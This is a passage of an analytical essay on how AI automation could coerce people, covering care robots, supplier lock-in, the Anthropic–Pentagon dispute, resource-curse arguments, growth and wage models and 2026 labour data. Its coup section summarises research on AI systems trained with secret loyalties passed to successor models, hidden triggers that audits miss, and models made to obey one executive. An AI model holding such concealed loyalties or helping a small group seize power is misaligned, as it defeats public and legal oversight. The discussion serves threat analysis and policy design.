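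A ban would be coercion under any definition that leaves morality out, because the state would enforce it with fines or worse. On Wertheimer's view, a justified ban would not be coercion. Motorists would at least know who made the decision and could vote against them.

### When the human alternative disappears

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for a situation in which one type of product, whatever its brand, replaces the other ways people used to meet a need. People can lose a choice this way without a ban or a dominant company. Many manufacturers sell cars in Los Angeles, but a city built around cars leaves little room for people who want to walk, and more competition between car makers would not help them.

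Human care could disappear in the same way. Suppose the 20 residents of a care home split the 200-dollar nightly cost of a human carer, paying 10 dollars each. If 18 of them switch to a cheaper robot, the other two would have to pay 100 dollars each to keep her. If they can't, the home dismisses her. Each of the 18 may have made a sensible choice, and none of them meant to deprive the other two of human care.

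The loss can be hard to reverse. If many homes dismiss their carers, the experienced ones leave the trade and colleges stop training replacements. A home that later wanted to rehire might find nobody to employ, even at a higher wage. Similarly, a generation that never learned to drive could not take over if automated cars stopped working.

The resident left with only a robot has a stronger complaint than the walker in Los Angeles. She cannot wash herself, and any reasonable list of needs would include being washed. She also depends on the home for meals, medicine and a bed. Kiener reports that some scholars think prisoners may feel unable to refuse any request from the people who control their surroundings. A resident can legally leave, but if she is frail and has nowhere else to go, she may feel much the same.

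The resident can complain about the manager's decision if he could afford a human carer and chose not to employ one, but if no carers are left to hire, he has nothing else to offer her. Either way, her "yes" to the robot is poor evidence that she wants it. This case is still hypothetical; in the Japanese trials described earlier, staff worked alongside the robots.

### Access in exchange for data

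A company whose AI learns from use has reason to care how customers use it as well as whether they pay. Patel suspects that AI companies already subsidise customers who share their sessions, and he expects such deals to favour difficult and valuable work. He thinks the companies may also withhold their best models from any business that will not let them train on its work.

Businesses will see the danger, he says, because a model that has spent months learning how a company works is costly to replace. Changing suppliers would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. But a business that avoids this dependence also gives up a model that improves with every session. If its competitors accept the terms, it is back in the parcel companies' game, and joining them means handing over its data.

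Most philosophers would call the subsidy an offer. Withholding the best model is also an offer if customers have no right to it. David Zimmerman, another of the philosophers Kiener discusses, argues that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, as when someone offers a badly paid job while preventing every other employer from hiring that person. By that test, a company that merely set strict terms would probably not coerce anyone, but one that bought up the suppliers with easier terms and closed them might.

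The business that signs such a contract may be giving away recordings of other people. Robot makers want video of skilled hands at work, and some companies now collect it on a large scale. In Karur, in southern India, employees of the data company Objectways have worn head-mounted cameras while folding towels, so that robots can learn from the footage. Those employees took jobs that consisted of making such recordings. The start-up Build AI, by contrast, has released 10,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that more than 2,000 factory workers wore during ordinary shifts. The footage can't show whether those workers felt free to refuse.

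A single worker has little bargaining power here. Suppose a warehouse offers each of its 1,000 packers 200 dollars to wear a camera, and recordings from any 500 of them would be enough to train a robot that replaces them all. One packer's refusal will almost certainly make no difference to whether the robot gets built, so she may as well take the money. If all 1,000 reason this way, they sell the recordings for 200,000 dollars in total. If moving to another job would cost each of them 10,000 dollars, together they lose 10 million. A union that could withhold more than 500 recordings could bargain over that loss.

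### The case for calling this ordinary progress

Few people today could live comfortably without electricity or a bank account, but few consider either oppressive. New products regularly replace old ones because most customers prefer the new ones. Shoppers gain from the parcel companies' lower prices, and the developers in the study could do more with AI than without it. Some residents would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger, and the alternative today is often an overworked carer who comes late.

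This is a good answer to anyone who treats every loss of an option as coercion, but it doesn't settle what happens to the people who lose. If 95 people each gain 100 dollars from a change and five each lose 1,000, the group is 4,500 dollars better off. The winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, but nothing makes them. A person who needs the old service may also lose something that money cannot easily replace, such as a carer who speaks her language.

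Progress also usually leaves the old option available for a while at a higher price, as people can still buy candles. The complaint is more serious when refusing the system means losing a basic need or a livelihood, and when even its users would vote to remove it if everyone had to give it up together. The case of the resident without a carer could meet the first condition, and TikTok seems to meet the second on some campuses. A taxi service that is only cheaper than its rivals meets neither.

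### Rules that keep people in the job

Some laws do the opposite and require a human worker. New Jersey has long barred motorists from pumping their own petrol, so every filling station there must employ an attendant. California's legislature has twice passed bills to require a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Such rules protect jobs and keep someone nearby for emergencies, but they also take the choice away from customers who would prefer the machine.

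A right to human service is narrower, because it applies only when somebody asks. The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative where appropriate. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that requires large companies to let customers speak to a person if they ask. European data protection law lets people contest certain important decisions that a machine has made alone, such as the refusal of a loan. None of these measures guarantees that someone who needs help bathing can get it from a human.

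In the home with 20 residents, such a right would cost 200 dollars a night. If only the two who want the carer must pay, each owes 100 dollars a night, and the right means little to anyone who cannot afford that. If all 20 share the cost, each pays 10 dollars, as they did before the robots came, and the carer is also there when a robot stops halfway through a lift. But the 18 who prefer the robot would be paying for a service they do not use, and some would object.

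A company could also technically comply with the rule by providing a person who only has time to agree with the machine. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while about half were approved without comment. Those reviewers were trained engineers checking work in their own field. A single carer handling night requests from 200 residents would have even less chance to overrule the robot, so a useful right would also have to set staffing levels.

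## Coercion by the owners of the machines and by governments

A care home can replace all its human carers with robots without anyone threatening it. The company that supplies the robots could then threaten to stop them within days unless the home accepts new terms. Lowfield could reach that position by gathering more data than its rivals, building a better system, and making it costly for customers to leave. Some of those customers would provide services that people cannot do without for even a day. A company that can only overcharge has market power. It gains power over people when a dispute with it could leave someone unwashed or stranded, and it commits coercion when it uses that possibility as a threat.

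### What it costs to leave

When Patel asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic how AI companies would make money, Amodei compared them to cloud providers, which rent out computing. Cloud providers earn high profits even though their services are very similar. Patel says this is because switching between them is slow and expensive. With AI, he can easily switch, starting a piece of software with OpenAI's Codex and finishing it with Anthropic's Claude Code. He expects switching to become harder, and suppliers to charge much more, once models learn each customer's business on the job.

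Suppose Lowfield's robots have spent a year learning a care home's routines, and a rival's robots would need 60,000 dollars of extra supervision to catch up. If the home plans three years ahead, Lowfield can charge up to 20,000 dollars a year more than the rival before switching would save the home money. The rival could offer to pay the 60,000 dollars itself, and might well do so if it expected to lock the home in afterwards. Paul Klemperer and other economists who study switching costs have described how companies offer bargains to new customers and raise prices once those customers are locked in. Early customers may therefore benefit from lock-in, but the danger grows when few rivals remain to make such offers.

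Software customers can still leave an AI provider fairly easily, as the quick changes of model among Vercel's customers suggest. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the code editor Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. The damage was limited, and the editor kept running, because Windsurf could buy capacity elsewhere and offer its users other good models.

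Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, offer further protection because a developer cannot take back copies people already have. Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0, one of its robot models, in February 2025. If such models stay nearly as capable as the best private ones, they limit what any supplier can demand.

However, an open-weight model would start with no information about the home or its residents. The home could give it any written notes it had kept, but could not transfer learned weights between models with different designs. The home would also need robots that accept outside software. If Lowfield's robots run only programs digitally signed by Lowfield, a home with ten of them would have to replace them all. At 50,000 dollars each, that would cost 500,000 dollars, far more than the 60,000 for relearning. Ordinary hardware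 could therefore create lock-in well before anyone solves continual learning.

### When a supplier can cut people off

The strength of a threat to withdraw service depends on what each side would lose. Suppose a care home pays Lowfield 100,000 dollars a year. If Lowfield leaves, it loses that sum, and the home can no longer wash or lift its residents. A national health service that buys robots for 2,000 such homes has more bargaining power, because Lowfield would lose 200 million dollars a year. Small customers are the most exposed, unless they bargain together.

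Sellers can already disable machines from far away. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian soldiers had taken nearly $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya but would not start, because somebody had locked it remotely. Few people would object to disabling stolen tractors, but the same control would work against a lawful owner who had criticised the manufacturer.

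Contract and competition law forbid some of these threats, and a court can order a company to keep supplying a customer. But the order could come weeks too late for residents who need a robot's help to get out of bed each day. A home could protect itself better by securing the right to keep running the last approved weights on the robots' own computers. It could also require Lowfield to leave a copy of its software with a third party, who would release it if Lowfield withdrew. Either arrangement would keep the robots working for a while, though without repairs or updates.

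Governments can be dependent customers too. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk. The designation excluded Anthropic's models from the department's systems and from defence contractors' work for the department.

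The company challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a law on risks in federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the department had reason to fear that a critical defence system might fail to engage when needed.

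The majority worried about the army relying on a system with the supplier's values built into its weights. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, worried about the government's power over its suppliers. She wrote that under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. Both worries are reasonable. A company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance could also refuse to help with an ordinary defence, and a government with the power to punish that refusal could also punish a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

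Ajeya Cotra considers how far this dependence could go in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*. Software developers already need AI to find and fix weaknesses that other AI systems can discover. If police forces and armies come to need AI in the same way, and one company's system is far ahead, the state might have to rely on that company for protection against its own AI. The company could train its system to obey its chief executive, or keep the best version for itself. Cotra notes that the leading companies are now only a few months apart and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. She expects a lead of a few months to matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

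### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Many officials refused to carry out his orders, and a general strike stopped trains, water and power. Kapp gave up after four days. A century later, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

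Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. If AI systems did these jobs, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help.

The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. Somebody inside an AI company could train a system with a secret loyalty, and the army might adopt it without knowing about that loyalty. If that system helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A few people could also keep a far more capable system to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that plotters might not need to replace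 a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces stayed out of the fight.

Their argument covers military robots and drones. Extending it to taxis, warehouse robots and care robots is an inference, and the best reason for it is the strike against Kapp. If machines had run Berlin's trains and waterworks, workers could not have shut them down by staying at home. Whoever controlled a taxi fleet could also deny people rides to a protest, block roads by stopping the taxis on them, and record who walked past. But taxis could not defend a ministry against soldiers, so a civilian fleet would be more useful for weakening resistance to a coup than for carrying one out.

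A general-purpose system might also move from civilian to military work with little new hardware. A warehouse robot that can load parcels can probably load ammunition, and the company could send it new instructions in an afternoon. A government that had approved the robot for warehouses might have no reason to check what else it could do.

The main practical objection is that armed forces change slowly. The Pentagon, for example, used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, describes the helicopters, drones and other equipment, worth about $400 million, that he was responsible for as a US Army company commander. He writes that AI agents that controlled the whole internet and the power grid could disable almost none of it, because people guard it, it is generally offline, and even the drones need crews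 to launch them.

Steckler writes about AI that acts on its own, so only part of his argument applies to human plotters. A president working with a few generals could order guards to open the gates. But as long as most weapons need crews, the plotters would also depend on those crews and would risk refusal, as Yoon did. The danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would grow with the share of the force that can operate without people. Steckler's account suggests that this share is still small in the United States.

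Machines also need people to keep them running. Suppose each of Lowfield's machines needs one hour of repair and cleaning for every 100 hours of work. The fleet's 160,000 machine-hours a day would then require 1,600 hours of maintenance, or 200 technicians on eight-hour shifts. They could halt the whole fleet by refusing to work, but 200 people are much easier to bribe or frighten than an army.

Divided ownership is a further obstacle, because a plotter who controlled one company's machines would face other companies' machines and other countries' armies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's output and no country earns more than a quarter. The obstacle would be much smaller if one supplier ran most of a country's robots, even if the supplier was small by world standards.

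A court has no troops of its own, but during a coup it can tell soldiers and officials whose orders are lawful. Its judgment has no effect on a machine trained to obey one man. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and want independent experts to check the systems for secret loyalties. These checks are difficult, because an auditor who doesn't know what triggers a hidden loyalty could run thousands of tests without finding it.

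Cotra also favours training models to obey the law instead of the company, and making companies sell any model they use internally so that none can keep its best system to itself. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance. She is less sure about trying to keep several companies equally capable, because a close race leaves each less time to make its systems safe. Selling every internal model could also give more people access to dangerous skills, so the rule would probably need exceptions, which companies could abuse.

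### Rulers who no longer need workers

A government could also neglect its people without a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits, and because they can remove leaders from power. AI that did most of the work would take away the first reason. A state that earned its money from AI companies would gain little by paying for schools, and a company that used machines instead of workers would pay no salaries. Many parents might still want a human teacher, but they would have no wages to pay for one, and the state would have no financial reason to help.

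Drago and Laine base this on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil abroad does not need a skilled population to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil wells still need some workers and eventually run dry. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essay from which their series grew, adds that such AI would make existing powers more effective and harder to displace.

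They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of state revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would be a sign that the curse had begun.

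Norway is also the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars per person, and its people live well. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This reply weakens the prediction for today's democracies, because many of them would also have working institutions before AI replaced their workers.

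Autocracies also vary in how well their people fare. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources, and one man ruled each country throughout. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's ruler to share the wealth. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can withdraw such benefits later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. This last point, like the coup argument, depends on the machines being loyal.

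The resource curse is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. If this finding is right, Drago and Laine's comparison supports their argument less than they suppose, although the loss of workers' bargaining power would still need an answer.

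Pensioners are a more familiar counterexample. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them, partly because they vote. Many care-home residents will never again earn a wage, and their care already depends on law, family and public money. However, today's workers pay for most of this support and expect the same when they are old. If nobody worked, people would have to rely more on their votes to secure it.

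AI might also make generosity cheaper. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI could bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom. If automation made an economy ten times larger, a tenth of its output could give everyone today's average income. A ruler who cared about people even slightly might pay that, and voters could insist on it. But if voters lost their power first, the payment would depend on the ruler's goodwill.

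### What governments can compel

A government that wanted to prevent any of this would itself have to coerce people. The table lists five kinds of compulsion, with examples of legal authority from late 2026.

| Measure | Who must obey | Authority | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or license deployment | Developers and operators | The EU's AI Act; vehicle permits in California and China | Published reasons and appeal to a court, where courts are independent |
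| Take control of a system | Owners and managers | Usually a new law or emergency powers | Consent of the legislature, a time limit and compensation |
| Force data sharing | Companies that hold the data | The EU's Data Act | Privacy law and protection of trade secrets |
| Tax and redistribute | Companies and their owners | Tax law | Elections and tax appeals |
| Police unrest | Protesters and strikers | Criminal and public-order law | Rights of assembly, warrants and officers who answer for their acts |

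#### Halting deployment

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Lowfield's large teacher model might count as general-purpose, but a student model that only drives taxis probably would not, so other product-safety laws would have to cover it.

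The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The companies promise to control their own models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can legally enforce the one-page document, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no government auditor or common test method. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage that allows for turning the promises into law later. Even as law, the promises would mostly concern what models can do and whether companies control them, and would not protect a care home from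 being cut off.

A regulator with the legal power to withdraw a system cannot use it safely if too many people depend on that system. An order to withdraw Lowfield's care model might be justified, but it would leave every home that had dismissed its carers without help that night. A regulator could instead stop new sales and leave existing machines running, much as China stopped companies adding driverless cars after the failure in Wuhan. It could also require each home to keep enough staff to manage for a few days without robots. Without such a reserve, the company could truthfully tell the regulator that a ban would harm the residents.

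#### Taking control

Governments can take over a company's decisions without buying it. In April 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law that let ministers order British Steel to keep its blast furnaces burning, while its Chinese owner kept its shares. That law applies only to steel, so ministers would need another law to keep care robots running. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property.

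A government can take over a company without gaining control of its supply chain. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a chip maker with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November. A government that seized Lowfield would get the weights, but the country that supplies the replacement motors might stop selling them.

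Nationalisation also creates the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because the state's leaders would control both the army and the machines. A legislature could reduce that danger by preventing any one person from changing the system alone. For example, robots could accept new weights only if the operator, a court-appointed inspector and a committee of parliament had each signed the file. This would slow urgent repairs, so the operator might need the power to stop a machine without the others' approval, but not to give it new abilities.

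#### Sharing data

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products the right to obtain much of the data those products generate and to have it passed to another company. A care home could use this right to give its robots' records to a repair firm. The right would be less useful to a rival robot maker, because recipients may not use the data to develop a competing product. It also excludes much of what a manufacturer works out from the data, so Lowfield would not have to hand over its weights.

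A government could order broader sharing of recordings to reduce a large fleet's advantage. At b = 0.3, a rival with a tenth of Lowfield's experience would make about twice as many errors with the same methods. Sharing all the recordings would remove that gap, but it would also send recordings of residents being washed to a second company. Regulators could limit the order to driving and warehouse data, or let rivals train on the care recordings in a secure centre without taking copies away.

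#### Taxing and paying out

A tax on robots would be easier to collect than a tax on software, because companies can move data centres abroad, while robot taxis and care robots have to be near the people they serve. That partly answers Drago and Laine's concern that a country which taxed AI companies to support its people would fall behind others.

The amount is harder to settle. A Lowfield taxi that works ten hours a day does the work of about 1.8 full-time drivers. If each driver would have earned 40,000 dollars a year, a tax that replaced all their wages would cost 73,000 dollars per taxi each year. That is everything Lowfield saves on drivers, so the company would have little reason to run the taxi unless it was also safer or attracted more passengers. A smaller tax could pay for retraining or part of the lost income. Companies would try to pass some of the tax on to passengers, and voters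 could object at the next election.

#### Policing unrest

People who lose their work to machines sometimes attack the machines. In 1812, Parliament made it a capital crime to break the knitting frames that English workers blamed for low pay and unemployment, and the government sent thousands of troops to the affected counties. In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo cars during demonstrations against immigration raids. Police are right to stop people from burning cars, but a government can also treat a peaceful strike or march as an attack.

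In most democracies, the right to assemble peacefully limits what the police may do. American law generally bars federal troops from police work, although the Insurrection Act lets a president make exceptions. A robotaxi fleet adds a new risk, because its cameras record everyone near a march. Courts could require a warrant for each request for footage and refuse requests for every face on a street.

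Police officers are another safeguard. An officer told to charge a peaceful crowd can hesitate, refuse or testify about it later. If robots replaced the officers, the government would no longer need the officers' consent. A law could require a named human commander to approve each use of force and answer for it in court, but one willing commander could still do with robots what once took hundreds of officers.

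## The range of outcomes for society

Rule by whoever commands the machines is only one possible outcome. The same taxis and care robots could become ordinary equipment, fund an income for everybody, or be scrapped because voters no longer wanted them. Much depends on how fast the machines spread, who owns them, how well skills transfer between sectors, and what governments do. The table groups the possibilities into six outcomes, which can overlap or follow one another in the same country.

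| Outcome | Speed | Ownership | Transfer between sectors | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread, most people still in jobs | Decades | Several competing suppliers | Weak, so each trade needs its own training | Ordinary licensing and safety rules |
| Abundance widely shared | Years to decades | Broad, or narrow but heavily taxed | Strong | Payments in place before wages fall |
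| Abrupt job loss with weak support | A few years | Narrow | Strong among similar jobs | Late or small payments |
| Rule by a few owners or officials | Fast, with one system far ahead | Very narrow | Strong, including from civilian to military work | Weak checks, or officials who join in |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Years to decades | Possibly broad | Strong, eventually reaching management and government | Approval of each step, with no view of the total |
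| Public rejection and withdrawal | Interrupted | Any | Irrelevant once people refuse the machines | Bans or suspended licences |

### How fast an economy of copies could grow

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could push the growth of world output above 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. They argue that a country that saves more can build more factories, but has to wait about two decades for new workers. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the country can use its savings to add labour too. Suppose a robot costs 50,000 dollars and earns 25,000 a year after running costs. If its owner spends all the earnings on more robots, the fleet will grow by half every year, as long as there is equally profitable work for each new robot.

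In the simplest version of Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if one AI worker costs no more than 150,000 dollars × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about 15,000 dollars. For growth that fast, a country would then need to save 20 per cent of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. But estimates of how much computing the brain does vary widely. If an AI worker needed ten times the hardware, the country would have to save everything it produced.

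The 15,000 dollars doesn't include arms or wheels. Erdil and Besiroglu mention advanced industrial robots that cost around 100,000 dollars each, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would rise to 83 per cent. With a 20,000-dollar body, it would be 36 per cent. Much office work needs no body, so on these figures explosive growth would be easier to start in offices than in care homes.

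Research could add to the effect, because more AI workers could produce more inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling the number of machines, without new technology, multiplied output by only a little over 1.6. Their calculation uses an estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find in the United States.

Growth is much slower in models where some essential tasks cannot be automated. Suppose a home visit takes an hour of washing and lifting, then an hour of talking to the client and deciding what she needs. A carer can make four visits in an eight-hour day. If a robot does the first hour's work instantly, the carer can make eight visits, but improving the robot further won't increase that number. The doubling also assumes that the same person can do both jobs. If separate staff wash and assess clients, and neither group can do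 the other's job, the number of visits stays the same however fast the robot is.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a general formula, in which automation multiplies output by

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here f is the share of tasks that machines cannot do, and machine work on all the others is effectively unlimited. The negative number ρ measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the exponent is −1, and automating half of them doubles output, as it does for the carer. When ρ itself is −1, extra machine work can make up for some of the missing human work, so automating half the tasks quadruples output and automating nine-tenths multiplies it by 100.

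Erdil and Besiroglu consider values of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14 plausible, because they match estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy. A care home probably has less room for such replacement than the economy as a whole, because extra physical care, such as more baths, can't meet a resident's need for company.

Even a hundredfold increase is explosive only if it comes quickly. Spread over a century, it amounts to less than 5 per cent a year, and it would have to happen within about 17 years to average 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu give widespread automation followed by explosive growth about even odds by 2100. They warn against putting much confidence in this estimate because it relies on economic models used far outside the conditions they were tested in.

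### What happens to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation would affect wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. In the model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Investment in more machines also raises wages, because it makes human work relatively scarce. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

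Their simulations cover four cases. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise at roughly the same rate, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while output growth eventually reaches 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

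Wages collapse because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. This can happen even while some tasks still require people. If automation advances faster than investment, those tasks can't employ everyone, and the remaining workers have to compete with machines.

If difficult tasks never run out, wages can keep rising, but only if automation stays below a certain speed. With the illustrative values that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines are taking over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate wages grow more slowly, and above 18 per cent they collapse. A scarce resource would make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh gave minerals a tenth of the economy's income, wages peaked after about ten years even though machines took over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks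 each year.

The model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so falling wages never make it poor. In real countries, some people own much more capital than others. Suppose an invented country has 100 people and a total yearly income of 5 million dollars, 66 per cent of it from wages. Everyone earns the same wage, but ten people own 90 per cent of the capital and the other 90 share the rest equally. Each of the 90 has an income of about 34,900 dollars a year. Automation then triples the country's income to 15 million dollars and reduces the share from wages to 5 per cent. The yearly income of each of the ten large owners rises from 186,000 dollars to nearly 1.3 million, while that of each of the other 90 falls to about 23,300.

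A 10 per cent tax on capital income, shared equally among all 100 people, would bring the 90 up to 36,000 dollars, slightly more than they had before. The economy in this example can therefore afford to protect everyone, but the market does not ensure that this happens.

### Slow spread and the labour evidence of 2026

If the machines' skills carry over poorly and regulators test each use separately, machines would take over driving and warehouse work one city or building at a time. Most people would still have jobs. Customers would benefit from cheaper services, and workers whose skills the machines complement would also gain. Drivers and packers would lose, though many would retire or move to other work before their jobs disappeared. The coercion would mostly come from employers who order staff to use the machines, and from the loss of services provided by people in places too small to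 support both those and automated ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this. Labour data from 2026 provide a partial check, though they mainly concern office software and are a poor guide to robots. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread job loss in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 4 per cent.

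Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and employment fell in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

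Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it predates ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they allow for differences in education. It is also larger in their payroll sample, which includes many large firms, than in national surveys.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have blamed AI too soon for the fall in junior hiring, because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested the two factors separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often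 indistinguishable from zero.

A plausible reason is that beginners learn from the people around them. WQCS's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that examined software engineers at one large technology company. Those who sat near their colleagues got about 20 per cent more feedback on their work. The company hired fewer new graduates when it went remote and resumed hiring them after it called staff back to the office. The researchers concluded that remote work explained nearly two-thirds of the rise in young graduates' unemployment across the United States between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

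Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap persists after they allow for remote work, so the disagreement is real, but the studies measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track how many young people hold jobs in exposed occupations, up to June 2026. Lambert and Schindler track the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025. They say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, and any recent effect would be hard to see in data that stop then.

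Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the job market. The unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not yet started searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This is consistent with the payroll gap, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed.

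Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports similar results for pay. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in jobs suited to remote work than in other jobs, but he found no consistent pay penalty in jobs exposed to AI.

*AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) adds that 88 per cent of young American graduates had jobs in September 2026, down one percentage point from three years earlier. Employment has also fallen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, which suggests that AI is at most part of the cause. However, Tedeschi cites research using US Census Bureau records that found lower employment and earnings among graduates of the most exposed subjects after late 2022. A study of young workers in Finland found no systematic effect.

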